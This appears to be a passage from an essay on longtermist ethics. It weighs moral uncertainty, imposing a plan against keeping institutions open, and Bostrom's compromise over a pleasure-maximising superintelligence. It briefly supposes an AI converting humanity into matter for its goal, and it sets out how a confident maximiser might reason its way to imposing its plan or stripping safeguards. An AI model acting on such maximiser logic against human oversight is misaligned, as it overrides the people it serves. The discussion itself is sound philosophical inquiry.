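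Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an extreme example of compromise. Suppose we build a superintelligent AI to do what is morally best, and total pleasure turns out to be all that matters. The AI might then convert everything, including us, into whatever matter produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humanity and giving the rest of the accessible universe, perhaps a hundred billion galaxies, to maximal pleasure. This would leave room for civilisations lasting billions of years while giving up about a hundred-billionth of the total. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, even if it were not strictly permissible.

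A strict maximiser would have to refuse the offer, though it seems generous to both sides. A hundred-billionth of the universe is a galaxy, with room for the 10^36 or more lives in Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenarios. If the maximiser needs nobody's agreement, sparing us is an enormous waste. The plan is also a poor hedge against being wrong about pleasure, because if friendship, knowledge and freedom matter too, nearly all of the universe goes to something of little value.

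### When uncertainty favours pluralism

Moral uncertainty alone does not give a maximiser reason to support a plural world, though many longtermists think it does. Suppose you are 51% confident that only pleasure matters and 49% confident that only rich, human-like lives do, and that both views assign the same value to a galaxy devoted to what they favour. Dividing the universe equally between the two achieves 50% of the possible value in expectation. Devoting all of it to pleasure achieves 51%, so the maximiser does that. Cremer and Kemp point out that the usual ways of weighing moral theories also tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh the rest once the future population is large.

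Uncertainty gives a much better reason to *wait*, if we can expect to learn. Let p be your confidence that your plan is the best one, and q the chance that an open society would eventually find the best plan and follow it. Let c be the share of the future's value that waiting would lose, for instance because humanity might die out in the meantime. If the best plan is worth 1 and any other plan is worth nothing, imposing yours has an expected value of p, and leaving the question open has an expected value of q(1 − c).

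| Confidence in your plan (p) | Chance that an open society finds the best plan (q) | Loss from waiting (c) | Value of imposing your plan | Value of keeping the question open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 10% | 51% | 63% |
| 51% | 70% | 30% | 51% | 49% |
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 90% | 70% | 10% | 90% | 63% |

A maximiser therefore rejects open institutions when they trust their own judgement sufficiently more than everyone else's, or think delay is too dangerous. Pessimism about society makes this more likely. If most futures fall far short by default, as MacAskill believes, q may be low, and someone who feels sure of the answer will be tempted to impose it. But the same pessimism should also lower p, because a would-be ruler could easily miss the few good futures too.

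History also suggests that p should be low. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people often failed to recognise great wrongs such as slavery, even when they were the victims. Today, religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists can each regard the modern world as a moral catastrophe, for reasons that the others reject, so many people who are certain about what matters must be mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that there is no reason to expect the right side to win a contest of force. A general rule that confident people may impose their plans would therefore favour whoever was strongest. A maximiser choosing rules for everybody should oppose that rule, but this argument would not persuade one who already holds power and is sure of being the exception.

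Open institutions have their own dangers. A world with many independent powers and different aims closely resembles Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition, and it would not stay open for long if any of those powers could destroy it. This is a good reason to centralise some control over weapons of mass destruction, but not over how people live. Bostrom says his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle interstate conflicts that could devastate civilisation.

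Even narrow powers may spread or become permanent, as emergency powers often have. Barrett and Schmidt's general approach to reform suits this problem. They suggest making institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning rather than designing them for one distant goal. For example, a surveillance law could expire unless a legislature renewed it, and it could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone searched the records. These safeguards would slow a government down in a real emergency, and a maximiser who expected one soon might want to remove them. Everyone else would then have to judge whether the emergency was real using only the information that government chose to release.
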